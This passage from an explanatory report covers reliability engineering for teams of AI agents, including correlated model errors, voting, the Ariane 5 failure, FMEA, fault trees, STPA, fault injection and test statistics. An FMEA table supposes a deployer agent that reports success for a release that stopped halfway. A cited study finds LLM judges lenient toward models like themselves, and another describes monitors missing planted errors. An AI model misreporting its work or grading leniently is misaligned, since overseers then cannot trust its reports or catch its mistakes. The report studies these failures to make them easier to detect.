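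Reliability engineers often handle shared causes with the beta-factor model. It splits each component's failures into a shared part, which strikes all the components at once, and a private part, which strikes each one independently. They usually write the shared fraction as β, but b avoids confusion with the transmission probability in the epidemic model. The probability that all n reviewers miss a bug is then about

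b·p + ((1 − b)·p)ⁿ

If b, the share of each reviewer's misses that come from a shared cause, is 20%, then each reviewer's 10% chance of missing a bug consists of 2% from the shared cause and 8% from causes specific to that reviewer. The probability that all three miss the bug is 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 2.05%, which is about 20 times the 0.1% for independent reviewers.

| Reviewers | Bugs that all miss, if independent | Bugs that all miss, if 20% of misses are shared |
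|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.00% |

The second reviewer is well worth having, but reviewers after the third add almost nothing, because the shared 2% remains however many there are. Cutting the shared fraction from 20% to 10% would lower the failure rate with three reviewers to about 1.1%, which adding reviewers alone could not do. The 20% is only an illustration, and the model is crude, since a real cause may mislead two reviewers but not the third.

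### What a majority vote can correct

The pⁿ formula applies only if a single objection is enough to stop a change. That rule also stops more good changes. If each of the three reviewers wrongly rejects 5% of good changes, together they will stop about 14% of them.

Majority voting reduces these false alarms. With three independent reviewers, the majority wrongly rejects only 0.7% of good changes. But a bug gets through if at least two of the three miss it, so the team misses 2.8% of bugs instead of 0.1%.

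A vote can correct a mistake made by a minority of the voters, but not one that most of them share, and in that case it may even suppress the right answer. If two reviewers rely on an outdated comment about a payment function, and a third reads the function and sees that it takes cents, the third is outvoted.

Voting also needs answers that can be compared. Two reviewers who both say "reject" clearly agree, but two agents that write a function differently may or may not agree. Wrong answers are less dangerous when they all differ, because then they can't form a majority.

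### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Software engineers proposed redundancy by voting long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voter compares the outputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes cost as a major obstacle, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. People have started experimenting with the idea again now that language models write programs cheaply.

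The classic test, from 1986, used ordinary software written by people. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th version they had good reason to trust.

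Six of the program versions never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed together.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can give wrong results with rounded numbers. Three points lie on a line when the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer handled only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson attributed the shared mistakes to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not to the specification, which had already been used in an earlier experiment. Working on opposite sides of the country didn't keep the programmers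 from making the same mistakes, as all the common faults in a preliminary analysis involved both universities.

The main critic in the bitter dispute that followed was Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming (and the first author of the definitions of fault, error and failure used above). He and his former students argued that the programming process had been casual, the task small and the testing inadequate, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson countered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own published studies, and that the critics had never tested for independence. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which reached the same conclusion as their experiment and included one of the critics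 on its team.

Knight and Leveson's reply is one side's account, but it is convincing on the narrow question of independence because they had counted failures, while their critics had only a conjecture about what a better process would achieve.

The same data also provide the best argument for redundancy. A single version failed about 700 times per million inputs, while a majority vote among three failed about 40 times, which made the system about 17 times more reliable. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed about once per million, so a designer who assumed independence would have overestimated the system's reliability by a factor of about 40. In the NASA study, voting reduced failures about thirtyfold.

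### Two identical computers on Ariane 5

Hardware components wear out at different times, so a spare usually works when the original breaks. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the report on the NASA study, points out that this reasoning doesn't apply to software, whose failures come from design faults. Identical copies of a program all contain the same faults.

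The European rocket Ariane 5, which involved no AI, had two units to measure its position and movement, with the same hardware and the same software. One was active, and the other ran alongside as a backup. On the first flight, in June 1996, both shut down about 37 seconds after the flight sequence began. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), it happened like this:

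1. Engineers had reused software from Ariane 4, including a routine that served no purpose after lift-off.
2. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so a number in this routine grew too large for the 16 bits of memory that the program tried to store it in.
3. The backup unit treated this as a hardware fault and shut itself down, as its specification required.
4. The active unit did the same within 72 milliseconds, so the flight computer had no working unit to switch to.
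5. The flight computer read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles to their limits. The rocket veered off course and broke up.

The two shutdowns had a common cause, since neither unit affected the other. The last step was a cascade.

Shutting down a suspect unit makes sense if the fault is random, because the other unit is then probably healthy. The board traced this rule to a culture that addressed only random hardware failures, and the redundancy covered only those failures. In its view, the rule had shut down two healthy units that could have kept sending their best estimates.

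### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Agents that run on the same model are in a similar position to the two Ariane units, although they aren't identical because their answers vary randomly. Models from different companies also tend to fail on the same questions, which limits the benefit of combining them.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They used two public collections of multiple-choice answers, one from 71 models and one from 349. In the 71-model collection, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. In the 349-model collection, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even after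 the researchers accounted for company and design.

Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because exam writers deliberately make some wrong options tempting. Even two people who had never met would choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. But when voters agree on a wrong answer, the effect on a majority vote is the same whatever the reason.

Models from different companies may still make the same errors. In the study, a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

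Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because they are both right. Their measure takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides by the most that could remain:

similarity = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

In the simplest case, two models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. They would agree on 82% of the questions if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

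Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct solutions. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a much smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and Meta's larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test. The researchers also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. A reviewer agent may therefore be most lenient towards mistakes it would have made itself.

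#### How many votes a panel is worth

In May 2026, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the problem as a single number. Nine models from seven companies decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors (0 if the errors are independent, 1 if they always coincide), their votes are worth

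k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

independent votes. With φ at 0.391, nine judges were worth about 2.2. As the panel grows, the value approaches 1 ÷ φ, so even a hundred such judges would be worth fewer than 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Kohli expected fewer than one such item if the judges had been independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%, so adding the other eight judges improved accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes also helped very little.

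Kohli repeated the test on a different task with definite answers, and there the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent votes. This addresses a weakness of the first test, where the "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 people and many of the items were ambiguous, so a model that disagreed with the majority may have had a point.

The panel consisted of models that were already somewhat old, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested up to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and counted how often they were all wrong on the same question.

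| Task | Models | Questions | All models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 67 | 330 | 5.2% |
| Programming | 18 | 63 | 7.9% |
| Science, free answers | Not the full 67 | 79 | 12.7% |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0% |

A vote can't be right on a question that every voter gets wrong, so these shares limit how accurate voting can be. In mathematics, no way of choosing among the 67 answers could be right more than 94.8% of the time. The multiple-choice result is less reassuring than it looks, because among dozens of models that guess, one will usually guess right. When Chen asked the same 79 science questions in both formats, only the free-answer version had questions that every model got wrong. That format is closer to agents' work, which mostly comes without a list of options.

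The counts are small, with 17 questions in mathematics and five in programming. An incorrect answer key or a faulty grading program would also make every model look wrong at once. Chen had to correct one grading program that had misjudged long-winded models.

#### Why checking pairs isn't enough

Chen also proves that we can't work out how often a whole group fails together from the correlations between pairs. A small example shows why. Take four equally common kinds of bug, A to D, and two teams of three reviewers:

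| Kind of bug | Who misses it in team 1 | Who misses it in team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | All three | Nobody |
| B | Only reviewer 1 | Reviewers 1 and 2 |
| C | Only reviewer 2 | Reviewers 1 and 3 |
| D | Only reviewer 3 | Reviewers 2 and 3 |

In both teams, each reviewer misses half of the bugs, and any two reviewers both miss a quarter, as they would if their misses were independent. But a quarter of the bugs get past all three reviewers in team 1, and none do in team 2. The individual and pairwise rates therefore don't determine how often a whole team fails together, and finding that out requires counting those cases directly.

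#### Different companies or better reviewers

For just two reviewers, the correlation is enough. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the standard formula for the chance that both accept a false claim. If each accepts a share p of false claims and their errors have a correlation of ρ, it is

p² + ρ·p·(1 − p)

One study tested 15 open models on five sets of true and false claims, partly by reading the models' judgements from their internal activity instead of their text. With one method of reading that activity, pairs of models from different families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But both models in a pair still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time when they came from different families, compared with 9.8% when they came from the same one. With another method, pairs from different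 families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

The formula shows why the gain is so small. For two reviewers who each miss 10%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and halving each reviewer's miss rate reduces them to 2.0%. So a team that has to choose between a more accurate reviewer and one from another company should probably choose the more accurate one. Kohli's data also support this, since the two judges in each of the three most strongly correlated pairs came from different companies.

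### The Six Sigma Agent

*The Six Sigma Agent*, a paper published in January 2026, makes an unusually strong claim for voting. It reports using cheap models that are each wrong 5% of the time to reach the Six Sigma manufacturing standard, which allows 3.4 defects per million opportunities.

The system breaks a job into small actions and gives each action to five agents. A program groups answers with similar meanings, and the largest group wins if it has at least 60% of the votes. Otherwise, more agents join, up to 13. The paper's first assumption is that errors are statistically independent if the runs use different random seeds. Different seeds produce different wording and sometimes different reasoning, but they can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

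The experiments don't test whether the agents fail independently. The paper describes tests on invoices, support tickets and contracts, but according to an appendix, the error figures "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", which assumes independence. The reported 3.4 errors per million was therefore calculated rather than measured, and it doesn't match the formula. For 13 independent agents that are each wrong 5% of the time, the formula gives about 1 error per million. The reported figure is the threshold of the Six Sigma quality standard.

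Under the voting rule, a wrong answer can also win if three of the first five agents agree on it, because their 60% share ends the vote before any others can join. By the paper's formula, at least three of five agents are wrong in about 1,160 cases per million.

The paper does consider correlated errors. It reports a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families, which is much lower than Kohli, Chen or Gorbett and colleagues measured. It also has a theorem for this case:

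error rate ≤ (1 − ρ) × (error rate if independent) + ρ·p

With ρ at 0.08 and p at 5%, the second term alone is 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million. Yet the paper concludes that the system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. This seems to be an algebra mistake, because its formula for the highest tolerable correlation gives one minus the correct value. For 13 agents, the correct limit is about 0.00005.

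Showing with 95% confidence that a system makes fewer than 3.4 errors per million actions would take about 880,000 consecutive error-free actions, and someone would have to know the right answer to each. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that for life-critical software, where the targets are stricter still, experiments can't justify the assumption of independence at all.

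Even so, 4,000 errors per million would be a twelvefold improvement on a single agent's 50,000. The system would be useful, but too unreliable to trust with a million payments.

### One provider, one version, one update

Agents can also fail together because they depend on the same service. Suppose three agents crash independently, each is down 1% of the time because of those crashes, and all three use a provider that is down 0.1% of the time. Crashes alone would stop all three at once for one millionth of the time. Provider outages would stop them all for a thousand times as long, so they would account for nearly all the time when no agent is working. That would still be true if a fourth agent used the same provider.

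An update to a shared model is harder to notice than an outage. If the provider changes the model so that it reads dates in a different order, the coder, tester and reviewer all change at once. They continue to agree with each other, so the operator can't detect the change by comparing their answers. Fleets of driverless cars that share one software version face a similar risk, as do backups stored in the same place as the original.

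Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026), in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, warn that relying on one provider creates a monoculture, like hiring everyone from the same institution. Their remedy is to mix providers, which should work better against outages and updates than against wrong answers. Two companies are unlikely to have an outage in the same hour unless they share a data centre, but their models may well have learned the same misconception from the same web pages. A team can also get some of the protection against updates without a second provider, by fixing the model version and moving one agent at a time to a new one.

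### When a second check is worth having

Extra checks can be worth paying for even when their failures are correlated. In the beta-factor example, three reviewers who have a fifth of their misses in common let through only a fifth as many bugs as one reviewer. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report that in 522 sessions with real users, critic agents with a veto caught over 90% of errors before the user saw them. The true share is probably lower, because the count leaves out errors that nobody noticed, but the checks would justify their cost even at a share well below 90%.

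Disagreement between judges also helps show which items a person should check. Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of the items on which it was unanimous, but on only 63.1% of the others. Voting made the panel barely more accurate than its best judge. This suggests using a second model more to flag items for review than to vote on them.

Also asking each reviewer the opposite question can reveal some errors that agreement would hide. Gorbett and colleagues had models judge pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models accept both statements, they share an error, and nobody needs to know which statement is true to detect it. But a model that is consistently wrong passes this test, as the tester would have by confirming that the payment function took dollars and denying that it took cents.

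Mixing models helps most when they are about equally good. Chen found that, among six models of similar accuracy, combining three different ones scored about 2.7 percentage points higher on average than combining three attempts by the best one. When Chen combined three models without regard to quality, the majority answer scored on average 10 points lower than the best of the three on a hard test, because two weak models could outvote a strong one.

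A new check helps most if it removes the particular cause that the others share. A reviewer from another company is still misled if it reads the same outdated comment. Buying a twenty-dollar card in a test shop and looking at the amount charged is a much simpler check, and it would have caught the gift-card bug because the comment doesn't affect what the payment function does.

In a formal check, a program verifies that code obeys a stated rule, so a language model's misconceptions don't affect the verification either. If the code base had separate types for dollars and cents, the compiler would have rejected the coder's change even if every agent had approved it. But someone has to state the rule, and if an agent takes it from the incorrect comment, the check will confirm that the code handles dollars even though that rule is wrong.

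Ariane 5 had this weakness as well. The engineers had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the specification for the two units, so even a proof that the software met its specification would not have revealed the problem. The inquiry board concluded that a ground test using simulated signals based on the real trajectory would have exposed it.

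## Predicting and measuring failures before deployment

The ground test that the Ariane inquiry board described would have worked because engineers knew which trajectory to simulate. Developers of agents rarely know so clearly what to test. They can borrow four methods from safety engineering: failure mode and effects analysis, fault tree analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis and fault injection. All four rest on assumptions that fit a pump or a relay better than a language model. The deployer in the gift-card team is a reasonable case to try them on, because its job is narrow and its mistakes reach customers directly.

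### Listing what each part can do wrong

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through a system component by component and write down every way each one could fail, along with the effect. They usually score each entry from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. With invented scores, part of the deployer's table might look like this:

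| How the deployer fails | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases yesterday's code | Gift cards vanish from the shop | 4 | 3 | 2 | 24 |
| Releases a change the reviewer rejected | A known bug reaches customers | 8 | 2 | 3 | 48 |
| Reports success when a release stopped halfway | Some customers see old prices | 6 | 4 | 7 | 168 |

The half-finished release ranks highest in the table because it is so hard to notice, although it isn't the most severe failure. But the gift-card bug isn't in the table, because the deployer released exactly the code that the reviewer had approved. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a similar case in which no single part seems to have failed. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician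 follows it.

FMEA also assumes a finite list of failure modes, such as a valve sticking open, sticking shut or leaking. Agents can fail because of faulty code or invented facts, and *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) also traces failures to how agents delegate work, how their internal state changes and how they react to what the environment returns. Pan and colleagues adapt FMEA to AI with a summary of twelve failure modes. One of them, "unsafe actions", covers more possibilities than anyone could write down if the agent has access to a company's servers. A team can use the list as a reminder but can't treat it as complete.

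### Working backwards from an accident

In a fault tree analysis, engineers start with one accident and work back through its possible causes. They join causes with OR if any one of them is enough, and with AND if all of them are necessary.

Suppose the accident is that the shop charges wrong prices for more than an hour. That requires a wrong price to go live AND the price alarm to stay silent. A wrong price goes live if the reviewer approves a bad change OR the deployer releases the wrong version. If these happen in 1% and 0.1% of releases, and the alarm misses 5% of wrong prices, the probability per release is about

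(0.01 + 0.001) × 0.05 = 0.00055

or one in 1,800. The tree also shows where effort pays off. A deployer that never picked the wrong version would lower the risk by only 9%, while halving the alarm's miss rate would halve it.

These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to get. Relay manufacturers have long records of how often relays fail, but nobody has such a record for deployer agents. Pan and colleagues point out that reports of AI failures rarely include how much people used the system, so we can't calculate a failure rate from the number of incidents. The multiplication also assumes that the alarm and the reviewer fail independently, which isn't true if whoever set up the alarm read the same outdated comment.

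A fault tree assumes a fixed structure too. This one has no branch for a coder that fixes an urgent bug directly on the live server, bypassing the reviewer and the deployer. Here the company can make the assumption true by giving only the deployer the password to the live server, so that code has only one way to reach customers.

### Unsafe actions and missing feedback

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed at MIT, is a better match for the gift-card bug. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), it looks for hazards that arise among components that are each working "as designed". Analysts first define the losses they want to avoid. They then diagram which parts control which others and what feedback each controller gets. From the diagram, they identify control actions that would be unsafe and work out what could lead to each one.

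*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a checklist for the unsafe actions. An action may be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of order, too long or stopped early. For the deployer, some of the entries could be:

| Problem | Unsafe action | Feedback behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Leaves the new version running while the shop undercharges | Nobody reports the amounts that customers pay |
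| Incorrect | Releases code that sells cards for twenty cents | "Approved" arrives without the reasons for approval |
| Mistimed | Releases before tests of the final version finish | Test results don't name the version |
| Stopped early | Updates half of the servers | Each server replies "OK" when the update starts |

The last column usually suggests the repair. It also shows why a more capable deployer might not have helped, since a model can't respond to a price it isn't given.

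STPA is easier to apply to agents than a fault tree because it needs no failure rates, but it also gives no probability of an accident. It assumes that the diagram of controllers stays correct. Its main drawback is the amount of work. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a system with only five components and 20 control actions could produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios. Language models can do much of the listing, but the analysis then depends on another fallible system. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to such a tool and found hazards including unlogged model calls and rules that changed between runs.

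Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, show how a developer can turn the results into rules that software enforces. In their example, an agent resolves calendar clashes. A user adds a private medical appointment, and the agent moves a work meeting and tells the user's coworkers why. Because this could violate the user's privacy, the researchers derive a rule that an email must leave out details that are private to someone other than the recipient. Separate software checks every email against the rule before the agent can send it.

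A program tested the idea in a formal model by searching every sequence of actions up to a set length. It quickly found leaks without the rules and found none with them. The guarantee applies to the model and depends on correct labels, so a private appointment marked as public would still leak.

Even so, this seems the most promising use of the older methods. The developer only has to list the actions to forbid, not every mistake the agent could make, and the rule still works after the provider updates the model. A similar rule could stop the deployer from releasing code if the approval refers to a different version. Doshi and colleagues recommend this approach for agents with narrow jobs, because it is hard to say precisely what a general-purpose agent must never do.

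### Breaking things on purpose

In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause faults and watch how the system responds. Doing this to live systems is called chaos engineering. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces the practice to Netflix's Simian Army, a set of tools that caused failures in the company's non-AI software.

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can slow a model's reply, make one of an agent's tools appear to be missing or interfere with messages between agents. It marks each injected fault in the log, so engineers can see what happened next. *MA-Mesh* (2026) also describes stopping an agent without warning, corrupting its prompt and combining several faults at once. In a team like the gift-card one, a tester could use such methods to give the deployer last week's test results and see whether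 it notices the date.

Unlike the three paper exercises, fault injection shows what the agent really does. But people can inject only the faults they think of, and the results apply to the version they tested.

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tried to base their faults on real ones in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The researchers had a language model classify 57,240 online discussions from 1,774 public tool projects. They then built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and introduces faults in the proportions they found. It could garble a character, substitute wrong words, return the wrong type of data, report an error, delay the reply or never answer.

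One study ran 25 tasks with three agent frameworks and two sizes of the open model gpt-oss. With faults, the average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The agents still finished between 88% and 97% of runs, depending on the framework and model, so counting only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the damage. The larger model kept no greater share of its score than the smaller one. The study covered only two models from one family, so it doesn't show whether the strongest current models are equally fragile.

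Part of the drop was also unavoidable, because about 91% of the faults in the mix were permanent and no agent can retrieve data from a tool that never works again. Iannillo and colleagues call the mix a stress profile because people are more likely to report persistent faults online. The mix gives the proportions of different faults but not how often they occur, so it can't supply the missing rates for a fault tree.

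Agents do worst when a broken tool appears to work but returns bad data. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent set-ups, most of them built on older or smaller models, against twelve kinds of fault. Average pass rates were between 8.6 and 10 out of 10 for the four kinds in which a tool failed to run properly, but between 4.2 and 5.2 for the four in which it returned bad data. Huang and colleagues found the same weakness when agents got wrong replies from other agents.

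*When Tools Fail* (2026) tested five recent open-weight models under various faults, including corrupted data with errors meant to be obvious to a human or an AI. The models completed only 22% to 37% of tasks on average. A hint raised these rates by one to six percentage points.

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) injected faults into the messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs. Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 80% ended in a failed task. Among failures with complete records, 21% gave no immediate sign of trouble, but the share was 76% when part of a message's content was missing.

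The team's layout affected success far more than its model did. Flat teams succeeded in 53% of runs with faults, compared with about 3% for sequential and hierarchical teams, mainly because agents late in the job could still get the missing evidence by another route. In matched comparisons, switching to a flat layout made 19% to 27% of the failed runs succeed, while switching the model did so for less than 5%. A developer therefore can't assume that a test of the deployer alone carries over to the team. Measurements of single agents can still be useful, however, and they helped Yu and colleagues predict how errors spread.

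Results from different benchmarks are hard to compare because researchers count faults differently. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026), the fault rate applies to each step that uses a tool. At a rate of 20%, a task with two such steps has a 36% chance of at least one fault, and a task with ten has an 89% chance.

### Every time or at least once

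Agents' results vary between attempts even when no tool breaks. Two common measures of success over repeated attempts are pass@k, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts, and pass^k, the share on which it succeeds every time. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep one that works, while pass^k is more relevant to a deployer whose agent acts directly on a live shop.

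Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of attempts. One always succeeds on nine out of ten tasks and always fails on the other. The second agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, and its attempts are independent.

| Agent | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on the same tasks each time | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Fails at random | 90% | 99.999% | 59% |

The shop should probably choose the agent that always fails on the same tasks, because people can learn which releases to handle themselves.

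At Princeton, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, built a broader set of twelve measures in four groups:

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same outcome, takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time.
- Robustness is how much of its accuracy survives faults, changes in data formats and rephrased instructions.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher on tasks it gets right.
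- Safety is how often it breaks rules and how serious the violations are.

For a task on which an agent succeeds with probability p, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². It is 0 if the agent succeeds half the time and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, so the measure makes sense only alongside accuracy. The random agent in the table would score 0.64.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general research tasks and 26 customer service tasks, running each task five times. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little, and on the research tasks it barely improved. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on the research tasks they were no better at telling which answers were wrong. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The newest models broke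 fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds remained the most common violation.

The overall score makes progress look somewhat slower than it was because it includes robustness to faults and to changed formats, where most models already scored close to the maximum. The high fault scores also seem to contradict Iannillo and colleagues' results. The results probably differ because the Princeton team used mostly stronger models and injected faults with a probability of 20%, so retrying often helped, whereas most of the faults Iannillo's team injected were permanent.

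One objection is that agents will become reliable anyway as models improve, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true at perfect accuracy but reply that current agents are far from it. The consistency formula partly supports both positions. An agent with a 99% chance of success on every task would score 0.96 for consistency, but the same agent would score near 0 on harder tasks where its chance of success is closer to 50%. Companies will need to measure consistency separately as long as they keep giving agents harder work.

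### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the deployer passes all n of its test runs. If it fails in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn) for small p. This chance drops to 5% when pn is about 3, so after n clean runs we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

*ANI-Gamut* (2026) uses the "rule of three" to plan tests of agents. Under this rule, showing that the damage rate is below 1% takes a few hundred runs without damage, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Iannillo and colleagues' 1,350 runs took about 58 hours. At that pace, 30,000 runs would take 54 days, though a company could do many at once. If one of the 30,000 runs failed, the test would only show that the rate is below about 1 in 6,300.

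Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high for a busy agent. A deployer with that rate would have a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 releases. When an agent makes many attempts at one long task, the risk also depends on how much progress it keeps after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates this risk for tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous task. In its example, the task has four stages, and the agent failed all ten attempts at each. If every later failure sends the agent back to the start, this record shows with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports that 1% limit for only ten attempts.

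The rule of three also depends on somebody noticing every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before trusting a study that reports none. If the gift-card team ran 30,000 releases against tests that expect 20, it would record no failures.

The record applies only to the version that produced it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes this a condition of any claim about reliability, and Pan and colleagues want developers to retest the affected parts after any change to the model, prompt, tools or workflow. If a provider updates its model every few months, a long test series may go out of date before developers can finish it. Strong earlier evidence can reduce the number of runs they need, but only if it still applies to the new version.

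Unexpected conditions are a more fundamental problem because they are, by definition, missing from the tests. Suppose one release in 1,000 involves an outdated comment, which always leads to a failure, and none of the tests includes one. The deployer could pass 30,000 tests and still have a failure rate ten times the bound. More tests of the same kind would only make the developers more confident in an incorrect bound.

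### Preparing for conditions nobody tested

Developers can't list every unexpected cause of failure, but many different causes look the same to an agent. When Zhou and colleagues disturbed the lower layers of a network, they found that different disturbances could produce the same visible fault, such as a missing message. A deployer that stops safely when test results go missing will probably do so whether the cause is a cut cable or a bug that nobody imagined. This is the best argument for stress tests, in which developers make conditions much worse than normal. Stress tests are less useful for estimating failure rates. Engineers can heat some electronic parts to age them faster at a known rate, but there is no known way to convert an agent's failures under stress into a failure rate under normal conditions.

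A staged release limits the damage from failures that the tests missed. The deployer might start with a test shop, then move to a version that 1% of customers see, and then to the whole shop. In the 1% stage, the gift-card bug would have cost about a hundredth as much, provided someone checked the payments before the next stage. A failure that occurs only during the Christmas rush could still go undetected if every stage takes place in spring.

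Monitoring a system in use is difficult. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) planted errors in documents and gave them to an early-stage auditing system. Their monitors couldn't distinguish these documents from clean ones because defects in how the system's parts fitted together hid the difference. The monitors did find those defects, and rules based on severity classes from failure mode and effects analysis cut more than 10,000 findings to 243 for people to investigate. The documents were synthetic, and most of the researchers work for Reins AI, a company in this field.

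Monitoring also has to account for how much a system is used. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 cases from 2017 to 2019 in which four companies' test cars in California left autonomous mode. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month. But the counts varied more than they would if the events were independent, and after allowing for this, the data were also consistent with no change. For Cruise and Pony AI, the evidence of a decline remained after this adjustment. Few operators of software agents publish anything comparable to miles driven, so outsiders can't do the same analysis for most of them.

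In a 2025 report from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, Reid and colleagues give companies similar advice. They recommend increasing an agent team's exposure to real consequences in stages and combining evidence from simulations, records of actual use, comparisons with a baseline and red teaming, in which people try to make the system fail. They argue that no single test of a language model is trustworthy enough, so a company should look for several kinds of evidence that agree. They leave the company to judge how severe each failure would be, so it would have to fill in the severity column of an FMEA table itself.

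Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) wrote the institute's follow-up for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, published in August 2026. They tell companies to start by asking who governs the agents. One organisation may control all of them, several organisations may share a set of rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. Most of the methods above assume that one organisation controls the whole system, as the shop does with the gift-card team. If the team's deployer began to negotiate releases with a payment company's agent, the shop could no longer inject faults into both sides or insist on a retest after the payment company's updates.

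Some of this is a legal duty in the European Union. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to perform consistently throughout their lives and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those caused by interaction with people or other systems. Providers may meet the robustness requirement through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after release, they must also reduce the risk that its own biased outputs distort what it learns. The article sets no maximum failure rate. It would cover an agent that screens job applicants but probably not one that releases code for a shop. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the rules for most high-risk systems would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI in regulated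 products.

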